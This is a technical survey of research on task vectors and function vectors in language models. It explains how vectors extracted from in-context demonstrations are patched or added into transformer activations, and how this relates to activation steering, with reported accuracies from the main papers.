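# Function vectors, in-context vectors and their relation to activation steering

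## Learning from prompts, steering by vectors, and the question of convergence

A large language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. As it does so, its internal state comes to contain a vector, a long list of numbers, that represents the task. In 2023 several research groups found ways to extract such vectors and put them back into the model while it processed a different prompt. The model then performed the task without the examples. These vectors are called task vectors, function vectors or in-context vectors, depending on the method. Around the same time, other researchers began adding vectors to a model's internal state to control the tone or topic of its writing, and called this activation addition or representation engineering. A steering vector is any vector added to a running model's internal state to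 change its output.

### Learning a task from a prompt

Given the prompt "hot, cold; big, small; fast, ?", a capable model continues with "slow". The prompt never mentions opposites, and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, called this in-context learning and studied it in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, typically with 10 to 100 worked examples in the prompt. Each worked example is called a demonstration, and the last, unanswered input is the query. They left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises one from its training. For antonyms, recognition is much more likely, since "hot" and "cold" often appear together in ordinary English text.

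To find out what the demonstrations contribute, researchers compare the full prompt with prompts that omit or corrupt them. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query: "fast, ?". (Brown and colleagues' zero-shot prompts also include an instruction in plain English.) A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but mixes up their outputs: "hot, small; big, cold; fast, ?". The words and punctuation are the same, but the pairs no longer show the antonym rule.

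A shuffled-label prompt contains far more information about the task than a zero-shot one. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, tested both on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, using six simple word tasks that included antonyms. They kept only queries that the model answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations. GPT-J scored 5.5% on the zero-shot prompts and 39.1% on the shuffled ones, and the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scored 8.2% and 52.3%. Presumably even wrong pairs show what sort of word should come next. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) had already reported a stronger effect for classification and multiple-choice tasks, where random labels barely lowered accuracy, but the range of possible labels and the prompt's format mattered a good deal. So a vector that restores the antonym task in a shuffled-label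 prompt has to supply less information than one that restores it from the bare query.

### Inside a transformer

GPT-3, GPT-J and Llama 2 are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J has 28 layers and the largest Llama 2 has 80.

Each layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. Attention heads move information between token positions, and each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The multilayer perceptron works on each position separately, so only attention can carry information about "hot, cold" to the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce "slow".

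Heads and perceptrons all add their output to one running vector per position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and compare it to a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the state at the last token after layer ℓ is

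hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ

where mₗ is the output of the multilayer perceptron and aₗⱼ is the output of head number j. An activation is any intermediate vector of this kind, whether a whole state h or the output of a single head.

Much of what follows depends on the residual stream being a plain sum. Elhage and colleagues showed that the heads in a layer act independently, so a researcher can study one head's contribution separately. They also point out that information in the stream persists unless a later layer removes it. A vector added at layer 9 therefore reaches later layers just as the outputs of the model's own layers do. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities.

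### Patching, adding and the logit lens

Patching, one of two ways to put a recorded vector into a running model, overwrites an activation with one from another run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) sets out the usual steps. For antonyms, an experimenter would run the model on a source prompt, "hot, cold; big, small; tall, ?", and save its activations. They would then run it on a destination prompt, "fast, ?", overwriting the activation at one chosen layer and position with the saved one, and check whether the output moves towards "slow". The source has to end in a different word from the destination, because otherwise the saved activation might already contain the answer, and the result would not be evidence about the task.

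What a patch shows depends on the direction of copying. Copying an activation from an intact prompt into a spoiled one tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying from the spoiled prompt into the intact one tests whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other, and that patching only detects what differs between the two prompts. For example, patching from an antonym prompt into its shuffled version can locate the antonym rule, but not whatever part of the model registers that the text is a list of English adjectives, because that is true of both prompts.

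Adding leaves the existing activation in place and puts the vector on top of it. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, write both operations as one formula:

h ← αh + λv

When α = 0, v replaces the old state, and when α = 1, v is added to it with strength λ. Replacing the state could erase the query word, "fast", which the model needs to produce the answer. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) avoids this by overwriting the state at an arrow after the query word, so attention heads in later layers can still retrieve the query from its own position. Addition has a different weakness because someone has to choose the strength. A vector that is too weak has no effect, while one that is too strong can override the information in the text.

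Researchers use "patching" inconsistently. Heimersheim and Nanda define it as overwriting, yet they list Todd and colleagues among those who use it, and Todd and colleagues overwrite head outputs to find the important heads but then *add* the resulting vector. Da Silva and colleagues count both overwriting and adding as patching, and call both steering. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) still had to specify that its patches "replace (not add)" the activation.

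The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing them. It multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers, to produce a ranking of words. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, applied it to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the activation at the token "Tower". When they copied that activation into a prompt about the Colosseum, the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". They also warn against reading too much into the lens, since a word that ranks highest in the middle layers may disappear by the end, and information that later layers rely on may not show up as a top word.

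### Word arithmetic and directions

The idea that adding a vector could carry meaning is older than transformers. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reports that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector whose nearest word is "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" acts as a reusable step from male to female. How often such steps work depends heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy questions but fell below 30% on a larger benchmark.

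The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features of their input, such as gender or sentiment, as directions in activation space. The strong form, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues note that the weak form, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute.

Word arithmetic cannot produce antonyms. Suppose a fixed vector v led from each word to its opposite. Then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, so hot + 2v = hot and v must be zero. Todd and colleagues use this argument to show that a vector which makes a model produce antonyms cannot be a step between word vectors. Rounding to the nearest word doesn't help, because v would have to reach more than halfway from "hot" to "cold" and also more than halfway from "cold" to "hot". If one fixed vector makes a model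 give the opposite of any word, the layers above it must help compute that opposite.

### Two things called a task vector

The term "task vector" has two meanings. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced it for a difference between weights. They fine-tune a model on a task, which means training it further on data for that task, and subtract the original weights from the new ones:

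τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pre-trained)

Adding a scaled τ to the original model makes it better at the task, and subtracting τ makes it worse. In one experiment, τ came from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments. Subtracting it from the original model reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, with little loss in the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

In a footnote, Hendel and colleagues credit Ilharco and colleagues with the term "task vector" and explain that, although the new vectors consist of activations, the motivation is similar enough to "overload" it. For GPT-2 XL, a weight-space task vector has about 1.5 billion entries and requires a training run, whereas a vector from the residual stream has 1,600 entries and requires only running the model on a prompt. The older meaning remains in use, for example in *Escaping Optimization Stagnation* (2025), so a search for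 "task vectors" returns papers on both kinds. Below, the term refers to activations unless otherwise noted.

### Two lines of work

The work on in-context learning began with questions about mechanism. Hendel and colleagues asked whether a model compresses its demonstrations into a single vector and then applies that vector to the query without going back to the examples. Their task vector is the state at the last prompt token. Todd and colleagues asked whether any internal state encodes the task itself. They required causal evidence that the vector makes the model do the task, because a correlation with the task would prove little. Their function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. In both papers, inserting the vector mainly tests an explanation, so if the model then completes "fast, ?" with "slow", the vector contained the antonym task.

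Research on behavioural steering aimed to change the model's output. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) suspected that models have abilities that no prompt brings out reliably, and they looked for a method that took less effort and gave firmer control than rewording prompts or retraining. Their method, activation addition, adds the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". They tested whether the output became more positive, less toxic or more about weddings, and whether it remained fluent. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) describes the current general method, which is to choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add the vector at certain layers while the model writes.

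### Four senses of "converged"

Both lines of research add vectors to the residual stream, but whether they have become one field depends on what "converged" means. It could mean that the papers cite each other, that they follow the same procedure, that researchers test the methods on the same tasks, or that one theory explains both.

Citation is the easiest sense of convergence to check and the least demanding. Todd and colleagues name activation addition and several related steering methods in a single sentence on related work, which shows little more than awareness of them. Shared procedure is a stricter test, because the two methods would have to compute the vector in the same way, insert it at the same places, and either both overwrite the existing activations or both add to them. It can also arise without contact between groups. Turner and colleagues report that another group independently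 developed a similar method for making models more truthful.

Without shared tasks, nobody can say which method works better. The prompt "fast, ?" has a right answer, "slow", while a film review can be more or less cheerful, and a method could be good at one task and poor at the other. A shared theory would have to predict when each kind of vector works and when it fails. The linear representation hypothesis is the obvious candidate, and *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats it as the foundation of representation engineering. But *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that it is "not one hypothesis but a family", so two papers can appeal to it and mean different things.

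Da Silva and colleagues describe task vectors and function vectors as steering methods and cover both with the formula above, which looks like convergence in vocabulary and partly in procedure. But the eleven tasks on which they test these vectors all come from the in-context-learning line. They include antonyms, past tenses, capital cities and translations, and none concerns sentiment or toxicity.

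## Task vectors reduce a set of examples to one hidden state

In October 2023, Hendel and colleagues argued that on simple tasks, language models come close to storing the rule behind the examples in a single hidden state and working from that. A model could instead complete "hot → cold, big → small, fast →" with "slow" without storing a rule, by comparing "fast" with the examples up to the last layer, the way a nearest-neighbour method labels a new item by looking up the most similar old ones.

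### Splitting the model into two functions

In learning theory, a hypothesis class is a family of functions h(x; θ) that have the same form and differ only in their parameters θ. For linear classifiers, h(x; θ) = θ · x, and training means finding a θ that fits the training set. If in-context learning works this way, the demonstrations are the training set, and the model computes a θ from them as it processes the prompt.

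Let S stand for the demonstrations, x for the query and T for the transformer, so that T([S, x]) is the model's answer to the full prompt. The hypothesis is

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

where A turns the demonstrations into a vector θ, and f applies θ to the query. Hendel and colleagues locate both inside one ordinary run of the model. The first L layers, at the arrow after the query, do the work of A, and the remaining layers do the work of f. The equation could fail in two ways. The arrow can read the query in the early layers, so θ might depend on x. The later layers can still read the demonstrations, so f might use S directly and not only through θ.

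The procedure removes both possibilities:

1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "hot → cold, big → small, tall →", and record the state of the last arrow after layer L. This state is θ, the task vector.
2. Run the model on "fast →" alone, and overwrite the arrow's state at layer L with θ.
3. Let the remaining layers finish and compare the output with "slow".
4. Repeat for each L on a development set (examples reserved for choosing settings) and keep the layer with the highest accuracy.

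θ may contain some information about the dummy query, "tall", but it cannot contain any about "fast". Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query, but this performed poorly. The second run contains no demonstrations. Its arrow is a placeholder, and any other token would work, because the patch replaces its hidden state.

### How much accuracy survives

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks covering operations on letters and lists, single-word translation, grammar and antonyms, and factual knowledge such as capital cities. They used seven open models: GPT-J, LLaMA with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and Pythia with 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion. The best L was an intermediate layer, at a similar position in all seven models despite their different depths.

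Averaged over the tasks, the patched models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with the full prompt, while the query alone reached only 10–20%. The averages hide a wide spread, as a few of the individual results show:

| Model | Task | Query alone | Query with task vector | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| LLaMA 13B | Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
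| LLaMA 13B | Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| LLaMA 30B | First item of a list | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPT-J | Uppercase to lowercase | 0.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| Pythia 2.8B | English to Spanish | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.76 |

For past tenses and capitals, the vector works nearly as well as the examples. For the first item of a list, it can barely improve accuracy because LLaMA 30B already returns the first item without it. In the last two rows, accuracy with the vector is less than half of what it is with the examples, so the equation is a poor approximation for those models and tasks.

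If θ represents the task, it should not depend much on which examples produced it. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task formed distinct clusters and lay closer together than vectors for different tasks.

### When the prompt and the vector disagree

Removing the demonstrations shows that the later layers can perform the task without them, but the layers might still use demonstrations that are present. To test this, Hendel and colleagues left demonstrations of one task in the prompt and patched in the vector of another task that takes the same kind of input.

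| Demonstrations in the prompt | Source of the patched vector | Accuracy on the prompt's task, no patch | Accuracy on the vector's task, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To uppercase | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In the last row, the prompt contains pairs like "go → went", but the patched model still produces the "-ing" form 95% of the time. The layers after the patch could have used those pairs to produce the past tense instead.

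The list result is weaker evidence. Without demonstrations, the seven models return the first item between 30% and 96% of the time, so a patch that only erased the "last item" rule would push many answers towards the first item. Erasing a rule can't explain the gerund result, because every model scored zero on that task from the query alone, so the vector had to supply the rule.

The experiment doesn't show whether the demonstrations also affect the answer directly, rather than only through θ, in a normal run. A weak direct effect could help when it agrees with θ and be overridden when it disagrees, and it could explain some of the accuracy that patching fails to recover. The scores also count only answers that are correct for the vector's task, so the remaining 22–23% in the first two rows could be answers to the prompt's task or plain mistakes.

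### Reading the vector as words

Since θ is an ordinary hidden state, the logit lens can turn it into a ranking of words. For LLaMA 13B, the top 20 words included "English" and "translate" for the French-to-English vector, and "capital" and "cities" for the capitals vector. None of these words appeared in the prompts, which suggests that the vector represents the task fairly abstractly.

The results for the other models are less clear. GPT-J's gerund vector produces "getting", "working" and "moving", and its capitals vector produces London, Paris, Berlin and Tokyo, which are sample answers rather than descriptions of the task. For Pythia 12B, the French-to-English vector produces "in", "and" and "the", although patching it in raises accuracy from 0.14 to 0.68. A vector can therefore work well even when the lens output has no clear connection to the task.

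Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied only simple tasks with single-token answers, and that more complex tasks might need more than one vector. They also did not explain how the model builds θ or how the later layers use it. Most later work on task vectors in this sense addresses one of these gaps.

### A blend of the demonstrations

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that a patched task vector works like one extra demonstration that is a weighted sum of those in the original prompt.

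They derived the idea in a much simpler model, a transformer with linear attention, which omits the step that turns attention scores into proportions. The model learns linear regression from its prompt. Each prompt contains pairs in which y = Wx for some unknown matrix W, and a blank token between x and y plays the part of the arrow. Dong and colleagues worked out where training can settle, that is, for which weights the gradient of the error vanishes. At such points the first layer does two jobs. It merges each x with its y, so that one position holds the whole pair, and it writes a weighted sum of all the pairs into each arrow. Up to scaling, the arrow's state is

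z = (Xβ, Yβ)

where the columns of X and Y are the inputs and outputs and β is a list of weights. When a researcher patches z into a prompt that contains only a query, the remaining layers process it as they would any other pair, with the blended input Xβ and the blended output Yβ.

These sums do not help the small model with regression, since models trained with and without the blank arrow tokens do equally well. The sums do help if training randomly deletes tokens, because the arrow tokens then hold backup copies of information that might be lost.

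Dong and colleagues found a matching pattern in a real language model by measuring which attention links most affected its error. At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own input. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on all the output tokens, and patching worked best at layer 13. When they disturbed one demonstration at a time, later ones changed the task vector more than earlier ones. The conjecture would also explain GPT-J's lens readings. If part of the vector is a sum of outputs, the model's output layer should turn it into a list of typical outputs, such as London, Paris and Berlin.

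### Tasks that run in both directions

A single demonstration can support only a limited guess about W. In the simplest version of the linear model, the guess is

W′ = (Yβ)(Xβ)ᵀ

This is a rank-one matrix, so W′ maps every input to a multiple of the same vector, Yβ. Suppose W′ must swap two vectors, sending x to y and y to x. Both results are multiples of Yβ, so y = cx for some number c. Applying W′ twice leads back to x, so c² = 1. A rank-one matrix can therefore swap x and y only if y is x or −x.

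To see whether language models have a similar limit, Dong and colleagues combined tasks with their inverses. After "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" the right answer is "d". They tested LLaMA 7B with ten demonstrations:

| Task | Task vector, each direction separately | Full prompt, both directions | Task vector, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase and uppercase | 0.91, 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present and gerund | 0.95, 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
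| Singular and plural | 0.78, 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and French | 0.84, 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| Copying a letter | n/a | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | n/a | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The patched model fails most clearly on letter case. With the full prompt, the model gets every answer right, but the patched model outputs the right letter and gets its case right only by chance. The English and French results are weaker evidence, because even the full prompt scores only 0.54. The patched model still handles copying and antonyms, which Dong and colleagues match to the two permitted swaps, y = x and y = −x.

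The results fit the prediction, but I doubt the derivation explains them as it stands.

The rank-one limit is too strict if taken literally. A matrix that returns only multiples of one vector could not turn 26 small letters into 26 different capitals either, yet the task vector does this with 91% accuracy. LLaMA presumably learned the letter pairs in training, so the vector only has to select the right operation. A simpler explanation may be that swapping a letter's case requires the model to detect the current case before choosing a rule, whereas copying and antonyms apply one rule to every input. Antonyms fit this explanation better than the rank-one limit, since vectors for words like "hot" and "cold" tend to lie close together rather than point in opposite directions.

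Dong and colleagues tested whether several task vectors work better than one by patching a different vector into every arrow of a prompt that still contained demonstrations. On two-way tasks with four demonstrations, LLaMA 13B scored 67.2% unpatched, 70.4% with a vector at the last arrow only, and 72.5% with vectors at all of them. They attribute the small gain to the direction of attention, which lets only the last arrow gather information from the whole prompt. They think this also explains why a single patched vector could override the demonstrations in Hendel and colleagues' experiment.

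### Prompts that mix tasks

If the vector is a weighted sum of demonstrations, a prompt that mixes two tasks should produce a vector between those for the two tasks. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) had already studied such prompts in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They gave Llama-3 70B a series of additions with answers in digits, English, French or Spanish, followed by "91 + 83 →". The model assigned about 52% probability to the answer in digits and 11% to 22% to the answer in each of the three languages.

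Xiong and colleagues then extracted task vectors from the smaller Llama-3 8B, averaging each over 100 prompts. When the prompts mixed examples of two tasks, the vectors lay roughly on the line between those of the separate tasks. With equal numbers of examples from three tasks, they lay near the middle of the three. This supports the idea of a weighted sum, although the plots show only two dimensions, which Xiong and colleagues chose because these separate the tasks.

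A stronger test is to build the mixture by hand. Xiong and colleagues took the vectors v₁ and v₂ of two tasks and patched in

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

As λ changed, the model's probabilities moved from one task's answer to the other's. But the patched model gave more probability to irrelevant answers than a model with a real mixed prompt, and its probabilities followed λ less closely. Xiong and colleagues concluded that averaging vectors is enough to produce a mixture of answers, but does not fully explain how the model handles a mixed prompt.

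The same picture may explain the failure on letter case. A prompt with equal numbers of "a → A" and "B → b" would put the vector about halfway between the two rules, and such a vector splits the probability between "D" and "d" whatever the query. The full prompt contains the information needed to choose between the rules, but averaging apparently removes it.

### Whether training produces a task vector at all

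Hendel and colleagues found task vectors in language models that were already trained, which leaves open whether every model that learns from its prompt must have them. To test this, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*. In their main set-up, they gave a three-layer model pairs in which y = w · x, where w was the task and changed with each prompt. Patching a recorded hidden state into a prompt with only a query gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for guessing. The full prompt gave a somewhat lower error than patching.

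In deeper models, however, information about the task spread over several layers, and in an eight-layer model patching did hardly better than guessing. Wider models had weaker task vectors for regression, perhaps because they could solve the problem directly without storing w. But for a task with discrete tokens, where the rule was ax + b (mod 1000), greater width made the vector clearer.

The prompt's format mattered even more. A task vector formed only when each output came directly after its input. With a separator between them, like the arrow in Hendel and colleagues' prompts, none of four extraction methods found one. Yang and colleagues suggest that a language model has learned from ordinary text what an arrow means and summarises the task there, while the separator is just filler for a model trained only on regression.

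This is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' analysis, in which the sums form at exactly those separators. Dong and colleagues used linear, bidirectional attention with explicit position codes, while Yang and colleagues used ordinary backward-looking attention without position codes. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Dong and colleagues also tested patching in their trained linear models only on rank-one mappings, which their theory predicts a single vector can handle.

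Yang and colleagues produced a strong vector by adding a term to the training objective that penalises the model when a patched state leads to a wrong answer. Patching then worked almost as well as the full prompt, but only if they placed the vector in a middle or late layer. Accuracy with full prompts stayed about the same. The new models also performed better on some unfamiliar prompts, such as those where the rule changes partway through, but worse when the inputs and weights were much larger than in training. A transformer can therefore learn well from its prompt without a compact task vector, and the vectors in language models result from how those models were trained.

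### Features that detect a task and features that carry it out

In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) decomposed the task vector using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large list. Researchers call these directions features and guess what each one represents from the texts that activate it. Working with Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, they averaged the arrow's hidden state over many prompts and added the result to the existing state at layer 12, whereas Hendel and colleagues' method overwrites the existing state.

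When Kharlapenko and colleagues fed a task vector straight into the autoencoder, it returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the vector rebuilt from them had less effect than the original. They therefore adjusted the features' weights to reduce the model's error on zero-shot prompts, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights to zero. This removed about 70% of the features and preserved the vector's effect. Because the method selects features by how well they perform the task, the set it finds is sufficient for the task but may not be the one the model normally uses.

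How the surviving features behave on ordinary text makes the result more convincing. One antonym feature activates on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the opposite appears. Kharlapenko and colleagues call these task-execution features. In prompts with demonstrations, 89.8% of their activation falls on the arrows, and adding one of these features usually improves only one task. Translation is an exception, because several translation tasks share a general feature and need another to specify the language.

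A second group, the task-detection features, activates when a task has just been completed, for example on "cold" after "hot →". These features have 96.8% of their activation on output tokens and their strongest effect at layer 11, one layer before the execution features. When Kharlapenko and colleagues switched off the detection features for a task, the matching execution features became much less active. The effect was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a verb into its gerund.

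For antonyms, the model detects at each output that an opposite has just appeared. Attention and the perceptrons carry this information forward to the arrow, where execution features make the model produce another opposite. The route from outputs to the arrow agrees with the attention pattern that Dong and colleagues measured, and it provides part of the explanation of θ that was missing in 2023.

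Only a few features make up the vector, but many more help produce and use it. Kharlapenko and colleagues searched layers 10 to 17 and counted a feature once for each type of token it acted on. They needed about 500 of these units to recover an average of 60% of the performance difference between the intact model and one with all such units switched off.

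## Function vectors sum the output of a few attention heads

Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues both published in October 2023, and both began with the whole state at the last token. Todd and colleagues averaged this state over many antonym prompts and added the average to GPT-J's state at layer 12 while the model processed a query with no examples. GPT-J then gave the right antonym 24.3% of the time. So the state contains the task, but probably much else too. Todd and colleagues looked for the parts that matter among the attention heads, the only components that move information between tokens.

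### Measuring the effect of one head

Let aₗⱼ(p) be the output of head j in layer ℓ at the last token of prompt p. Todd and colleagues took 100 prompts for each task t, each with ten demonstrations and a query that the model answers correctly, and computed

āₗⱼ(t) = the average of aₗⱼ(p) over the prompts for task t

The prompts have different demonstrations and queries, so averaging should cancel most of what is specific to one prompt, such as the word "fast", and keep what the prompts share.

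Next they ran the model on a shuffled-label prompt p̃ and overwrote the output of that one head with its average. The head's causal indirect effect (CIE) is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer y:

CIE = f(p̃ | aₗⱼ := āₗⱼ(t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model assigns to y after prompt p̃, and ":=" means overwriting. The name comes from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through a given intermediate step. The cause here is a set of correct demonstrations, and the intermediate step is the head.

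As an invented example, suppose the model gives "slow" a probability of 0.10 after the shuffled prompt "hot, small; big, cold; fast, ?", and patching in one head's antonym average raises this to 0.22. The head's CIE on this prompt is 0.12. If its CIE on a second shuffled prompt is 0.04, its average for antonyms is 0.08. If the same head averages 0.05 on capital cities and −0.01 on past tenses, its average indirect effect (AIE) over the three tasks is (0.08 + 0.05 − 0.01) / 3 = 0.04.

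A head with an AIE of 0.04 would be among the strongest in a real model. The highest value was about 0.053 in GPT-J and 0.037 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, so no single head restores a task. Most heads have no measurable effect. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) reports that the distribution of AIE scores peaks at zero and has a long tail of a few influential heads.

### From heads to a vector

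For GPT-J, Todd and colleagues computed the AIE of each head over 18 tasks, with 25 shuffled prompts per task, and kept the top 10 of its 448 heads. More heads brought little improvement on most tasks. For the largest Llama 2 they kept 100 of 5,120. If A is the set of chosen heads, the function vector for task t is

v(t) = Σ āₗⱼ(t), summed over the heads in A

They then add v(t) to the last token's state at about a third of the model's depth, which is layer 9 in GPT-J and layer 26 in the largest Llama 2:

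h′ₗ = hₗ + v(t)

The set A is the same for every task. Only the averages change, so computing a vector for a new task requires some prompts but no new search for heads.

In prompts with demonstrations, the chosen heads attend mostly to the output words, such as "cold" after "hot". Kharlapenko and colleagues later found their task-detection features on the same tokens. But the heads sit in different layers, and one of GPT-J's ten is in layer 24, so adding the sum at layer 9 inserts that head's output fifteen layers early. Todd and colleagues justify this by noting that all layers write to the same residual stream and that earlier work swapped adjacent transformer layers with little harm. That evidence doesn't cover a shift of fifteen layers, and later work revisited the issue.

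### How much of the task the vector restores

Todd and colleagues report average accuracy on six tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, capital cities, English to French, past tenses and plurals.

| Model and intervention | Shuffled-label prompt | Zero-shot prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J alone | 39.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-J with the average state of the layer | 79.5% | 9.5% |
| GPT-J with the function vector | 90.8% | 57.5% |
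| GPT-NeoX (20 billion weights) alone | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-NeoX with the function vector | 90.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights) alone | 52.3% | 8.2% |
| Llama 2 with the function vector | 96.5% | 83.8% |

The test keeps only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so the 57.5% is the share of GPT-J's successes that the vector reproduces, not its accuracy on antonyms or capitals in general. When Todd and colleagues repeated the zero-shot test on GPT-J with all queries, accuracy fell only slightly on a few tasks.

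The second row shows that adding the summed output of ten heads works much better than adding the whole state in the same way. It is not a fair test of Hendel and colleagues' method, because that method overwrites the state at the best layer.

GPT-J's zero-shot results varied widely between tasks. In one set of runs, the function vector gave 83.2% for capitals, 48.2% for antonyms and 19.7% for past tenses. GPT-J averaged 46.1% on 34 further tasks, and Llama 2 averaged 74.2%. The vector had little effect in GPT-J on a few tasks, including synonyms and labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

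Todd and colleagues also tried the antonym vector on ordinary sentences. They gave GPT-J an unfinished sentence about a word, added the vector at the last token and at every token the model then generated, and checked whether the antonym appeared within five tokens. Adding the vector raised the success rate from 0–2.7% to 46.0–67.7% across five sentence patterns. One pattern asked for a synonym, but the model still gave the antonym 52.7% of the time, such as "heal" for "injure". Behavioural steering also keeps the vector in place while the model writes as standard practice, so the two procedures are similar in this test.

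### A higher score can hide the wrong task

A vector can increase accuracy without representing the intended task. The forum post *The imposters among us: function vectors that ace every check* describes a case in Llama 3.2 3B. Each of the twelve tasks was to move a month forward by a different number of months, k (for k = 3, "March" becomes "June"), and each task had its own vector. The vectors came from attention heads chosen for their causal effect, as in Todd and colleagues' method.

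When the demonstrations drew on all twelve months, the vectors mostly worked. When they drew only on September to December, the patched model answered with a month next to the query 95% of the time, regardless of the shift k. Average accuracy still rose from 0.08 to 0.26, but a neighbouring month is the correct answer for shifts of 1 and 11, and getting three of the twelve shifts right would be enough for 0.25. The vectors were highly stable, with separate halves of the prompts giving nearly identical results. The model could perform the shifts when it had the same demonstrations in its prompt.

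The likely cause is repetition. Prompts from the four-month set contained about three different months on average, compared with 8.6 for the full set, and a prompt with so few distinct inputs may fit more than one rule. The result covers one model and one family of tasks. It does little to weaken the finding on capitals, because no other simple task would produce 83% of the right cities. It matters more where the evidence is a modest gain averaged over several tasks. An easy safeguard is to identify the most plausible wrong task and count its answers too.

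### Rebuilding the vector from words

Todd and colleagues applied the logit lens to function vectors to test whether they work simply by making a set of words more likely, such as every capital city. The capitals vector decodes to "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris", and the past-tense vector to "received" and "changed". The antonym vector decodes to words that suggest reversal, such as "counterpart" and "negate", while the French vector decodes to fragments with no clear meaning.

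They then built new vectors that produce the same words. For each function vector they took the lens's probabilities for the top k tokens, called Q, and searched for the vector v̂ whose own lens output D(v̂) came closest:

v̂ = the v that minimises the cross-entropy between Q and D(v)

Cross-entropy measures how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. The fit was nearly perfect, so if the words were all that mattered, v̂ should work as well as the original.

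| Task (GPT-J, zero-shot) | Function vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalisation | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital cities | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tenses | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plurals | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

A vector matched only on the top 100 words partly works for capitals and plurals, but barely works for the other four tasks. The last column is less informative than the 100-word test, because a good score there may only mean that the search came close to the original vector. A vector has far fewer entries than the vocabulary has tokens, so an exact match on every token would almost determine its direction.

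Two other results also suggest that the vector does more than make certain words more likely. With "South Africa" as the query, the capitals vector raised the log probability of "Pret", the start of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3, so the later layers evidently combine the vector with the query. Accuracy also falls sharply when the vector is added more than about two thirds of the way through the model. In the largest Llama 2, the drop comes after layer 48 of 80. A vector that only made certain words more likely should work at least as well near the end, where few layers remain to change its effect.

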